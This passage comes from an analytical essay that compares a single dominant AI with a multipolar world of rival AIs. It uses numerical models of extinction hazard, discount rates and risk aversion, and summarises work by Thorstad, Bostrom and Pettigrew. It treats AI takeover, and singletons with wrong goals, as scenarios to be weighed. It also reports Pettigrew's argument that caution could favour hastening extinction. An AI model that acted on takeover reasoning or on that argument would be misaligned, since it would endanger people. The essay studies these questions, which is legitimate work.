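Bostrom's argument can still hold if danger is high only for a while. The time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity faces high risk for a few centuries after it invents powerful technology, then becomes safe if it survives. A multipolar world would do much better in that case. Suppose terminal hazard stays at 0.05 per century for 200 years and then disappears, while recoverable catastrophes continue as before. The world then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving those 200 years, and M rises to 0.55. If c is 0.25, the multipolar world is better than the singleton as long as the dangerous period lasts less than about 350 years.

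The table gives M for several patterns of hazard. The singleton scores 0.52 throughout.

| Terminal hazard | M if disasters are losses (c = 0.25) | M if they cost nothing (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per century throughout | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 for 200 years, then none | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 throughout | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 20 per cent risk per century throughout | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 20 per cent for 200 years, then none | 0.40 | 0.54 |

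The hypothesis does less to support the case for a multipolar world if the present danger is very high, because at 20 per cent per century, more than a third of multipolar worlds would end before they became safe. If disasters also count as losses, the singleton is the better outcome whether or not the danger passes.

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. People who consider the present unusually dangerous generally blame new technology, but future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. They need some reason to expect risk to fall sharply and stay low, and Thorstad examines three possible reasons.

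Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser. Ord lists virtues a civilisation could acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would happen or how it would reduce risk enough. He takes unity as an example. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people might neglect a global danger because most of the victims would be foreigners. If all countries merged, the new government would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to act. Thorstad thinks his opponents need a far larger change than that.

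The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise mechanism, using a model in which producing consumer goods creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, another television adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from extinction, so it becomes rational to move workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for some centuries, but under a range of assumptions it then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that it fits the dangers people worry about most. Engineered plagues and rogue AIs come more from advances in technology than from consumption, and safety research can create new dangers, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

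The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. This is especially doubtful in a multipolar world, because each power pays the full cost of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. A singleton wouldn't have that problem, although one with the wrong goal might protect only itself.

The third candidate is space settlement, since a single disaster is unlikely to strike several planets. Thorstad accepts that this protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord, whom he cites, puts all natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A hostile superintelligence or the makers of a deadly virus could probably reach Mars. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but they would take many millennia to build, far beyond the baseline's horizon.

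*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that some dangers come only once. Nuclear war is a risk for as long as nuclear weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition that people either survive or don't. Some feared dangers may also turn out to be impossible. If nobody can ever build a superintelligence, the risk from it was always zero. Assuming the same risk every century therefore overstates the danger from such causes.

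This is a good reply to anyone who simply extends a high present risk into the distant future. It is weaker as a defence of a world with many rival AIs, where each power may keep building more capable systems and the dangerous transition could therefore happen repeatedly. The essay concedes that some risk might persist after superintelligence arrives unless a benign AI gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

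It also suggests that such a benign singleton might neutralise the remaining existential risks, and gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that this or something else secures humanity's long-term survival. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. In this comparison, that outcome can't count as a success for multipolarity itself, because the multipolar world would have become a singleton. Over a thousand years, a 10 per cent chance of safety after the first two centuries would raise M only from 0.47 to 0.48.

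### When many powers become one

The baseline treats every terminal catastrophe as the end of all value, but a multipolar world can also end because one power defeats or absorbs the others. Suppose that the terminal events, which occur at a rate of 0.05 per century, always produce a singleton with the baseline's expected score of 0.52. On average, 21 per cent of the thousand years would come after that event, which would add 0.21 × 0.52 to M and raise it from 0.47 to 0.58.

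In this case the multipolar world is certain to score higher than the singleton, because its score is now an average of 0.6, its own value after recoverable catastrophes, and 0.52, the singleton's value. It could score lower only if ordinary life in it were worse than life under the singleton.

Some multipolar worlds would probably end in extinction and others in a singleton. If the total rate of these endings is held at 0.05, the multipolar world stays ahead when at least 43 per cent of them are singletons. If singletons instead form at a rate of 0.05 in addition to the full terminal hazard, M stays at 0.47, because a singleton's lower expected value per century is almost offset by the protection it gives later centuries from extinction.

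A singleton that emerges after centuries of rivalry might differ from one that forms at the start. War could favour the most ruthless AI. If every rivalry ended in a singleton with a wrong goal, that singleton would score 0.2 and M would be 0.51, slightly below the score of an immediate singleton. The delay could also give people time to learn how to specify an AI's goal. If that raised the chance of a right goal from 0.4 to 0.6, the later singleton would score 0.68 and M would be 0.62. With the other inputs unchanged, the multipolar world would match an immediate singleton if the later one had only about a 3 per cent chance of having the right goal. But the war that decides the winner could easily remove this advantage, because a rivalry that ends in conquest may first come close to ending in extinction.

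## Choosing a horizon and a discount rate

The baseline counts only 1,000 years, so a terminal catastrophe in the year 900 destroys only 100 years of the multipolar world's future. If we counted 10,000 years, the same catastrophe would destroy 9,100. If we cared less about value the later it came, the catastrophe would hardly matter. The comparison therefore depends on how many years we count and how much we discount the later ones.

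### How far ahead to count

If a year of value counts the same whenever it comes, the singleton scores 0.52 at any horizon, while the multipolar world's score falls as the horizon lengthens. It falls because a larger share of the period comes after a catastrophe is likely to have happened.

| Horizon | Multipolar score (M) | Singleton's score (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 590 years | 0.52 | 0.52 |
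| 1,000 years (baseline) | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 years | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 years | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Hazard and horizon affect the undiscounted score only through their product, so the hazard must be ten times lower to give the same score over a horizon ten times longer. The break-even hazard is 0.029 per century over 1,000 years, 0.0029 over 10,000 years, and about 3 in 100,000 over a million years. Anyone defending a multipolar world over a very long future therefore needs to argue that it becomes almost perfectly safe. If the danger ended after 200 years, for instance, extending the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 years would lower M only from 0.55 to 0.54.

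A cut-off at 1,000 years is harmless only if the two futures are equally good afterwards. Here they are not, because the multipolar worlds that ended before then stay ended. Our inability to predict anything beyond 1,000 years therefore doesn't justify ignoring what comes later. A cut-off is also a strange way to value time, since it gives the year 1,000 full weight and the year 1,001 none. A discount rate reduces the weight of later years gradually, but it needs its own justification.

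### Why economists discount

The usual starting point is a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Economists call it the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra pound of consumption loses value the later it comes. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if μ is 2, it does a quarter as much.

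The two parts are added because their effects compound. If consumption grows at rate g, the good that an extra pound does falls at rate μg. Pure time preference reduces the weight of that good at rate δ. With growth of 2 per cent a year and a μ of 1, people are twice as rich after 35 years, and an extra pound does half as much good as it does today, even if δ is zero.

This is a sensible reason to discount money, but it doesn't apply to our scores, which measure value. If people in the year 500 are rich, an extra pound does little for them, but their wealth doesn't make a happy year of their lives worth less than a happy year today. Any expectation that future people will be much better off belongs in the estimate of how good each future is. British civil servants have long made the same distinction. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), part of the Green Book, the government's manual for judging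 public projects, sets a rate of 3.5 per cent for most costs and benefits but only 1.5 per cent for effects on life and health. The lower rate omits the wealth term because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

Another good reason to discount is that the future may never arrive, but h already covers this risk. If we also added the baseline hazard of 0.05 per cent a year to the discount rate, we would discount the singleton's later centuries for a danger it doesn't face in the model.

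The one exception is a hazard that strikes both worlds equally often. It affects the ranking exactly as a discount rate would, so we could include it in r instead of h. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes might qualify, but Ord estimates their risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent a year, which is far too small to change any result here.

### What official rates contain

Governments and their advisers publish discount rates that combine these reasons. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, written for the British government in 2006, used a rate of about 1.4 per cent a year. Stern rejected pure time preference, so the rate consisted of his 0.1 per cent for extinction risk and 1.3 per cent for growing wealth. The Green Book's rate of 3.5 per cent has a different breakdown.

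| Component | Stern Review | Green Book, February 2026 | Does it belong in r here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 1.0% | No, h and c cover it |
| Growing wealth | 1 × 1.3% | 1 × 2.0% | No, the scores measure value |
| Total | 1.4% | 3.5% | |

For our purposes, then, Stern's rate is zero and the Green Book's is 0.5 per cent.

The Green Book's allowance for catastrophe would be especially misleading if we borrowed it. Read as a yearly chance of extinction, 1 per cent would give humanity only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. The Treasury doesn't mean it that way, and describes the allowance as covering unpredictable disruptions, such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because projects tend to bring the largest benefits when people are already doing well. Freeman and Groom (2026) complain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*,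 an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, that the allowance combines existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified quantities.

They recommended a headline rate of 3 per cent, which the government has since adopted, as the University of York (2026) reported in November. They start with 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, add 1.25 × 1.5 per cent for growing wealth, and subtract 0.5 per cent because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. The result is 1.875 per cent, which they round to 2 after looking at bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice. They then add 1 per cent because projects tend to pay off in good times. So the recommended cut in the headline rate doesn't change pure time preference, the only part that matters here.

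Official rates also aren't designed for futures this long. The February guidance gives standard rates only up to 125 years. For longer periods, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials assess the effects on welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound. Value 1,000 years away counts for about 1/150 of its full amount at 0.5 per cent a year, and about 1/22,000 at 1 per cent.

### The discounted score

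To discount value, we give the value that arises in year t a weight of e^(−rt). In the best feasible future, value arrives at a constant rate of 1, and its discounted total over T years is

(1 − e^(−rT))/r

For the multipolar world, we multiply the discount weight by the chance of surviving to year t, e^(−ht), which gives e^(−(r+h)t). A surviving world is worth m(1 − c) as before, so the discounted total is

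m(1 − c)(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r + h)

We divide this by the benchmark's total to get the score:

M = m(1 − c) × r/(r + h) × (1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(1 − e^(−rT))

When the horizon is long and r is above zero, the last fraction is close to 1 and M is roughly m(1 − c)r/(r + h). Here r and h must be in the same units. A hazard of 0.05 per century is 0.0005 per year, so at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, M is roughly 0.6 × 0.01/0.0105, or 0.57.

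That is above the singleton's 0.52, which doesn't change because the singleton achieves the same share of the benchmark in every year. A rate of 1 per cent is therefore enough to reverse the baseline verdict. At that rate, the first century has 63 per cent of the total weight, and the multipolar world has a 95 per cent chance of surviving it.

The break-even rate is about 0.27 per cent a year, at which a year of value a thousand years from now is worth about 7 per cent of one today. The Green Book's pure time preference of 0.5 per cent is higher and gives M = 0.55. So two economists who agreed on every fact about AI could rank the futures differently just because one used Stern's rate of pure time preference and the other used the Green Book's.

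Discounting also makes the horizon much less important. At 1 per cent a year, M is 0.57 whether we count 1,000 years or 10,000. Even for an endless future, the break-even rate is only 0.33 per cent.

The discount rate has an equally large effect on the argument that a percentage point of extinction risk matters as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom (2003) assumed no time discounting in that argument, though he thought his conclusion could hold with some. If the future is very long and the annual discount rate is r, a delay of D years reduces discounted value by a fraction of about rD, as long as rD is small. One percentage point of risk is then as bad as a delay of one year at a rate of 1 per cent, and as bad as a delay of 1,000 years at 0.001 per cent. Safety could still take priority over speed at the lower rate, but at 1 per cent the two have nearly equal weight.

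### Early losses and late losses

Discounting favours the future whose losses come later. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials who appraise projects across generations also publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. This kind of profile makes the reversal easier to understand. In the baseline, the singleton's expected loss is 0.48 in every year, while the multipolar world's is 0.40 at the start, 0.43 after 100 years and 0.64 after 1,000. The multipolar world does better until about year 286 and worse from then on, and discounting reduces the weight of those later years.

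Discounting can also favour the singleton, if its losses come late. Suppose wrong goals ultimately retain no value, so s is zero, but a singleton with a wrong goal serves people perfectly for its first century. Perhaps its values match ours in familiar circumstances and diverge only when it can remake the world. Without discounting, the good century is a tenth of the horizon and S = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, just below the multipolar world's 0.47. At 1 per cent a year, the good century has 63 per cent of the weight and S rises to 0.78, far above the multipolar world's 0.57.

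| Discount rate per year | Multipolar world | Baseline singleton | Singleton whose wrong goals do harm only after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 0.27% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.5% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 3.5% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In this example the break-even discount rate is only about 0.11 per cent, and the singleton scores higher at any rate above that. At 3.5 per cent, a singleton with a 60 per cent chance of eventually destroying everything of value would score 0.98. Many people will take that as a reason to reject high rates for questions like this.

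Discounting also gives little weight to later repair. If a world worth 0.8 replaced every wrong singleton after 500 years, the singleton would score 0.70 without discounting and 0.52 at 1 per cent a year. Discounting also reduces the value of slow progress in the multipolar world. If m rises from 0.4 to 1 over the thousand years, M is 0.40 without discounting and 0.33 at 1 per cent.

### Does wellbeing matter less because it comes later?

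The comparison now depends on pure time preference. Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. He allowed for the greater uncertainty of effects on posterity, but that is a matter of probability, which our comparison already includes through h.

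Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody would say that an injury matters a little less for every mile between us and the victim, even though we are often less certain about our effects on distant places. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, it seems not to matter whether this happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen also imagined someone who learns at twenty-one that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 400 million deaths today.

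These arguments persuade many economists. The research centre CETEx told the Treasury's review that any rate of pure time preference above zero favours present generations in a way that is hard to justify morally. HM Treasury itself cites Stern's conclusion that such a preference is indefensible when a decision irreversibly transfers significant wealth from the future to the present. In its February guidance, the Treasury asked officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for projects longer than 50 years. Freeman and Groom kept the 0.5 per cent rate, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion, though they admit that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce. Even a perfect estimate would only show how impatient people are. A person may reasonably prefer a small treat now to a larger one later in their own life, but it doesn't follow that they may discount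 somebody else's life.

One argument for a positive δ appeals to special duties. Most people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and perhaps more to their grandchildren than to people thirty generations away. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom Thorstad cites, has explored whether such partiality could justify discounting the wellbeing of future people.

Parfit replied first that the special concern should stop falling at some point, since we presumably owe no less to people in 900 years than to people in 800. He also replied that it permits us to benefit those close to us first, but hardly to do grave harm to those far away. The first reply has a large effect on the numbers. If we give the first century full weight and every later century half weight, M is only 0.48 and the singleton stays ahead. The multipolar world leads only if the first century counts for more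 than eight times as much as each later one. A constant rate of 1 per cent produces its result by continuing to reduce the weight of distant people long after any plausible difference in kinship has gone.

According to the argument from excessive demands, if future people count equally and there are a great many of them, the present generation may have to give up nearly everything for their sake. Ramsey noticed that his own rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. In the simplest growth model, where savings always earn the same return, the best saving rate without pure time preference is 1/μ of income, which is 80 per cent with Freeman and Groom's μ of 1.25. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought demands like this unreasonable, so he accepted some pure time preference.

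But moderate discounting hardly solves the problem. If savings earn 5 per cent a year, a δ of 0.5 per cent lowers the best saving rate only from 80 to 72 per cent. To lower it to 20 per cent, δ would have to be 3.75 per cent, far above the 0 to 1 per cent that the Treasury regards as plausible. Parfit replies that if morality shouldn't demand enormous sacrifices, we can say that no generation has to make them, without pretending that later suffering matters less. It seems right to apply this here, because ranking two futures doesn't require a sacrifice from anyone. The limit on sacrifice becomes relevant when somebody decides what to do about the ranking.

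The case for a zero discount rate is therefore stronger when we are asking which future is better. Someone asking which future they have more reason to work for could still give some priority to the people close to them.

### If nobody knows the right rate

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that a person who is unsure about the discount rate should average the weights that the possible rates give to a future benefit, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the right rate for a public project is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent a year. A benefit of £1,000 in 300 years is worth about £50 today at the lower rate and practically nothing at the higher one, so its expected value is about £25, the same as discounting at a single rate of 1.2 per cent. At the average rate, 3 per cent, it would be worth 12 pence. Over long periods the lowest possible rate accounts for nearly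 all of the average weight, so the effective rate declines with time.

Official rates decline for this reason. The Green Book's February schedule starts at 3.5 per cent, drops to 3 per cent after 30 years and to 2.5 per cent after 75. Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to check how much decline the evidence supports. Ordinary ups and downs in growth justified almost none. Uncertainty about whether growth might slow for a long period justified a fall of 0.75 percentage points over a century, with little decline after that. But this uncertainty is about growing wealth, a term we have already removed, so it gives us no reason to lower δ over time.

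Weitzman's arithmetic can still help someone who is unsure about δ. Suppose they think zero and 1 per cent a year equally likely to be right. There are at least three ways to combine the two:

- If they average the rates, r is 0.5 per cent, M is 0.55, and the multipolar world leads.
- If they work out M at each rate and average the scores, the result is 0.52, practically a tie.
- If they average the weights, as Weitzman recommends, M is 0.48 and the singleton leads.

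Averaging the weights gives the zero rate more influence because the thousand years contain ten times as much value at that rate as at 1 per cent. This is reasonable if a year of wellbeing today is worth the same on both views. Weitzman dealt with uncertainty about economic returns, where money today provides a common unit. With moral uncertainty, people who reject the common unit could average the scores instead, which gives each view an equal say.

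The same reasoning applies to the hazard, and is less controversial there because the hazard is an ordinary uncertain quantity. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per century. Over 10,000 years, M would be 0.06 at the higher hazard and 0.38 at the lower one, an average of 0.22. At the average hazard of 0.055, M would be only 0.11. Uncertainty about h therefore makes a long horizon lower the multipolar world's value less, though in this example the singleton remains far ahead.

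### Counting only people who exist now

A person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist also gives most of the weight to the near future, even without pure time preference. On this view, value 500 years from now matters only if someone alive today is still there to enjoy it.

In our formula, counting only people alive today works like a discount rate equal to their yearly death rate. If they have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, 2.5 per cent of those still alive die each year. The number who can benefit from year t then falls as e^(−0.025t). With r at 2.5 per cent, M is 0.59 and the multipolar world is the better of the two. A constant death rate isn't realistic, but the result doesn't depend on the exact pattern of deaths, since almost everyone who counts will be dead before the multipolar world's accumulated risk becomes serious.

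Advanced AI could change the death rate itself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that a superintelligence could develop rejuvenation medicine and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average. He compares launching such a system immediately with never launching it, if the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

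(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the medicine added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. He likens the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom asks when to launch a superintelligence and doesn't compare one dominant AI with many, but his figure for lifespan changes the result of that comparison. If people in both futures live for 1,400 years on average, the death rate is only about 0.07 per cent a year, M falls to 0.49, and the singleton is ahead again. The two futures are equal at a life expectancy of about 375 years, so someone who cares only about existing people should prefer the multipolar world if they expect shorter lives than that, and the singleton if they expect longer ones.

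This assumes that both futures bring the same medicine at the same time. If only one future brought it, and the benchmark included it, the other would score about 0.03. On this view, how quickly each world develops and shares medicine could matter more than anything else in the comparison.

One can also combine the view with pure time preference. Bostrom treats mortality separately from his discount rate, for the same reason that we keep h out of r. If we add a 3 per cent rate to his simple comparison and assume constant death rates, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent, because discounting gives most of the extra centuries little weight. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 72 per cent. He finds that discounting favours waiting for more safety work when the launch mainly makes life longer, but can favour an earlier launch when it also makes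 life much better, since every year of waiting postpones the improvement.

In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out factors that matter to an overall judgement. One is that many existing people want their grandchildren to do well and humanity to continue after them, as well as caring about their own lifespans. If fulfilling those wishes counts as benefiting them, later centuries regain some weight, and the case for the multipolar world that assumes ordinary lifespans becomes weaker.

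## Maximising expected value or avoiding risk

Every verdict so far has come from adding up the values of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By this rule, a guaranteed future worth 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Many people would much prefer the guarantee. The singleton's score of 0.52 relies on a 40 per cent chance of a perfect future, so someone who dislikes risk might reject it even though its expected value is higher. But the multipolar world is risky too, with a 39 per cent chance of ending within the thousand years, and it isn't obvious which a cautious person should prefer.

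### Diminishing value and diminishing utility

A person may prefer the guarantee because they think that extra resources add less and less value, or that value has an upper limit. A middling future may then have most of the value of the best one. This is a view about how good outcomes are, so someone who holds it can still maximise expected value. Suppose the baseline's figures for a wrong singleton (0.2) and a surviving multipolar world (0.6) measured the share of resources put to good use each year, and value rose with the square root of that share. Those two worlds would then be worth 0.45 and 0.77 a year, and the scores would be 0.67 for the singleton and 0.61 for the multipolar world. The singleton's lead would grow slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06.

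Someone else might agree about how good every outcome is and still dislike the gamble. Economists usually represent this attitude with a concave utility function, in which utility rises more and more slowly as value increases. Wilkinson explains in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that utility in this sense differs from value because it also represents the agent's attitude to risk. With a square-root function, an outcome worth 0.25 has a utility of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed 0.25 and a coin toss between 1 and 0.

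The singleton's expected utility is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × √0.2 = 0.668. A multipolar world that ends after a share x of the thousand years is worth 0.6x, so its utility is √(0.6x). Averaging this over every date at which the world might end, and including the 61 per cent chance that it lasts the full period, gives 0.663. The singleton is therefore as good as a guaranteed value of 0.447 and the multipolar world as good as a guaranteed 0.439, so this degree of risk aversion removes most of the singleton's original lead. Using a fourth root instead, which represents stronger risk aversion, puts the multipolar world ahead by 0.803 to 0.801.

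The scores in this section have to measure value without relying on gambles, for example by adding up wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale is based on gambles, so it already includes some caution, and applying a square root to it would count that caution twice. Anyone who doubts that value can be measured without gambles should include all their caution in the scores and leave out the square root.

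### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a different account of caution, called risk-weighted expected utility. It leaves the utilities alone and changes the weights, so that worse outcomes count for more than their probabilities and better outcomes for less. If an option has a worse outcome with utility a and a better one with utility b, and the better one has probability q, then

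REU = a + r(q)(b − a)

The person is sure of getting at least a, and the second term adds the possible improvement. The risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, turns the probability of that improvement into a weight. If r(q) = q, the rule gives ordinary expected utility, and if r(q) = q², the person is cautious.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the rule with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from each new species however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. But if Sheila squares the probabilities, its risk-weighted value is 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she goes to the first. Since each bird adds the same utility,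 diminishing returns can't explain her choice.

When there are more than two outcomes, we list their utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and add up each step from one to the next. The weight of a step depends on the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least uⱼ)) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁), summed from j = 2 to n

This rule violates independence, the axiom that mixing the same prospect into both options can't change their ranking. The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) presents it as a lottery with 100 tickets.

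| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| B | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| C | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B is certain, and C to D, because both are long shots and C has the larger prize. The two choices differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. So under Independence, anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. Squaring the probabilities allows the common preferences for B and C. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, A comes to 0.99 and B to 1, while C comes to 0.020 and D to 0.012.

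### How caution changes the baseline

For the singleton, the worse outcome has a value of 0.2, and there is a 40 per cent chance of gaining a further 0.8. Squaring that probability gives S = 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.33.

In the multipolar world, each possible end date is a different outcome. Every extra year of survival adds a little value, and the rule weights that year by the square of the chance of reaching it. The chance of reaching century t is e^(−0.05t), and its square is e^(−0.1t), so squaring the probabilities has the same effect as doubling the terminal hazard. This lowers M from 0.47 to 0.38, and the multipolar world is now ahead.

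We can make the person more or less cautious by replacing the square with another power, k. The risk-weighted scores are

S = s + pᵏ(1 − s)

M = m(1 − c)(1 − e^(−khT))/(khT)

So a cautious person ranks the futures the way an expected-value maximiser would if the chance of a right goal were only pᵏ instead of p and the terminal hazard were k times higher.

| Caution (k) | Singleton (S) | Multipolar world (M) | Better future |
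|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 0.52 | 0.47 | Singleton |
| about 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Equal |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 | Multipolar |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Multipolar |
| about 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Equal |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | Singleton |

As caution increases, the multipolar world at first compares better with the singleton, then worse. A mildly cautious person worries that the singleton has a 60 per cent chance of achieving only 0.2. The multipolar world does worse than that only if it ends before about year 333, which has a 15 per cent chance. But as k rises, the rule gives more weight to the worst possible outcome. For the multipolar world that is extinction at the start, which is worth nothing. A singleton with the wrong goal still achieves 0.2, so someone who cared only about the worst case would choose the singleton.

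The second reversal requires extraordinary caution. At a k of 5.5, Sheila would give up an even chance of 100 new species for a guarantee of three. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That means r(0.5) = 1/6, or a k of about 2.6, where the multipolar world leads by 0.34 to 0.27. If Buchak is right about the limit, reasonable caution can reverse the baseline verdict but can't produce the second reversal.

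The second reversal is also fragile, because it treats 0.2 as a guaranteed minimum, whereas in the baseline 0.2 is an average over many wrong goals. The spread of values behind that average matters to a cautious person. Suppose half the wrong goals are worth 0.4 and half are worth nothing. The singleton's expected value is still 0.52, but with squared probabilities its score falls from 0.33 to 0.29. It never regains the lead, however cautious the person is, because its worst outcome is now as bad as extinction and much more likely than a very early end to the multipolar world.

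If wrong goals lead to something worse than extinction, extreme caution supports the multipolar world outright. If the singleton has a 60 per cent chance of a right goal and wrong goals are worth −0.1, it beats the multipolar world on expected value by 0.56 to 0.47. But at a k of 2 it trails by 0.30 to 0.38, and at a k of 5 its score is below zero.

Even a remote chance of such a future can change which world scores higher. Suppose that one percentage point of the 60 per cent chance of a wrong goal leads to a future worth −1, as bad as the best feasible future is good. The singleton's expected value falls only from 0.52 to 0.51, but at a k of 10 its score falls from 0.20 to 0.09, below the multipolar world's 0.12. This assumes that a multipolar world can't produce the same misery, which is doubtful if rivals carry out threats or one of them eventually takes over.

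The formula for M also treats m as certain. This assumption is easier to defend when there are many independent AIs, because their total achievement varies less than that of a few.

### Pettigrew's argument

If caution can make a singleton look worse than extinction, it might do the same to the future as a whole. Pettigrew argues that it does, given the assumptions of many longtermists, who think that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. His argument has four premises:

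- The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, using some of your own attitudes and some that morality sets.
- The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
- In moral choices you should use your own probabilities and your own attitude to risk, provided they are rational and reasonable, but morality's measure of how good outcomes are.
- As things stand, a moderately cautious person who follows this rule should give money to a charity that hastens human extinction peacefully, in preference to one that prevents extinction or to doing nothing.

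The last premise rests on a model with four possible futures. Pettigrew measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life and assumes, for the sake of argument, that only human pleasure and pain count. The two long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. In the long miserable future, most people suffer without relief, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. The final column gives the results of his rule with k = 1.5.

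| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

Each donation changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. On expected value, preventing extinction is clearly the better cause. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so a donation to that cause is worth about a billion years of very happy life. By Pettigrew's comparison, saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 years.

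Caution reverses the ranking because it gives much less weight to the best outcome and more to the worst. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is its tiny probability raised to the power of 1.5, which makes it about 300 times smaller. The weight of the miserable future, the worst outcome, rises by half. After weighting, the happy future contributes about 0.3 trillion and the miserable one about −1.5 trillion. Any donation that makes both futures more likely is then harmful, and one that makes extinction more likely is beneficial.

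A k of 1.5 is not extreme. With that k, Sheila would give up an even chance of 100 species for a guarantee of about 35. Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the present chance of extinction is. It depends more on how good the happy future is. If art, science and other achievements make that future more than about 2.5 times as good without making the miserable one worse, someone with a k of 1.5 should again try to prevent extinction. With a k of 1.6, even an eightfold increase isn't enough to change the result.

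Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines a climber leading seven others on one rope. She must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If she falls, everyone will be badly injured. Five of the eight would attempt it and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when we might harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Since most people are fairly cautious and future people probably will be too, even someone who enjoys risk may have to choose as a cautious person would.

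Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to act on this conclusion. Many readers will take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermists' ethics, and he says he doesn't know which assumption to give up.

### What it implies about a bad singleton

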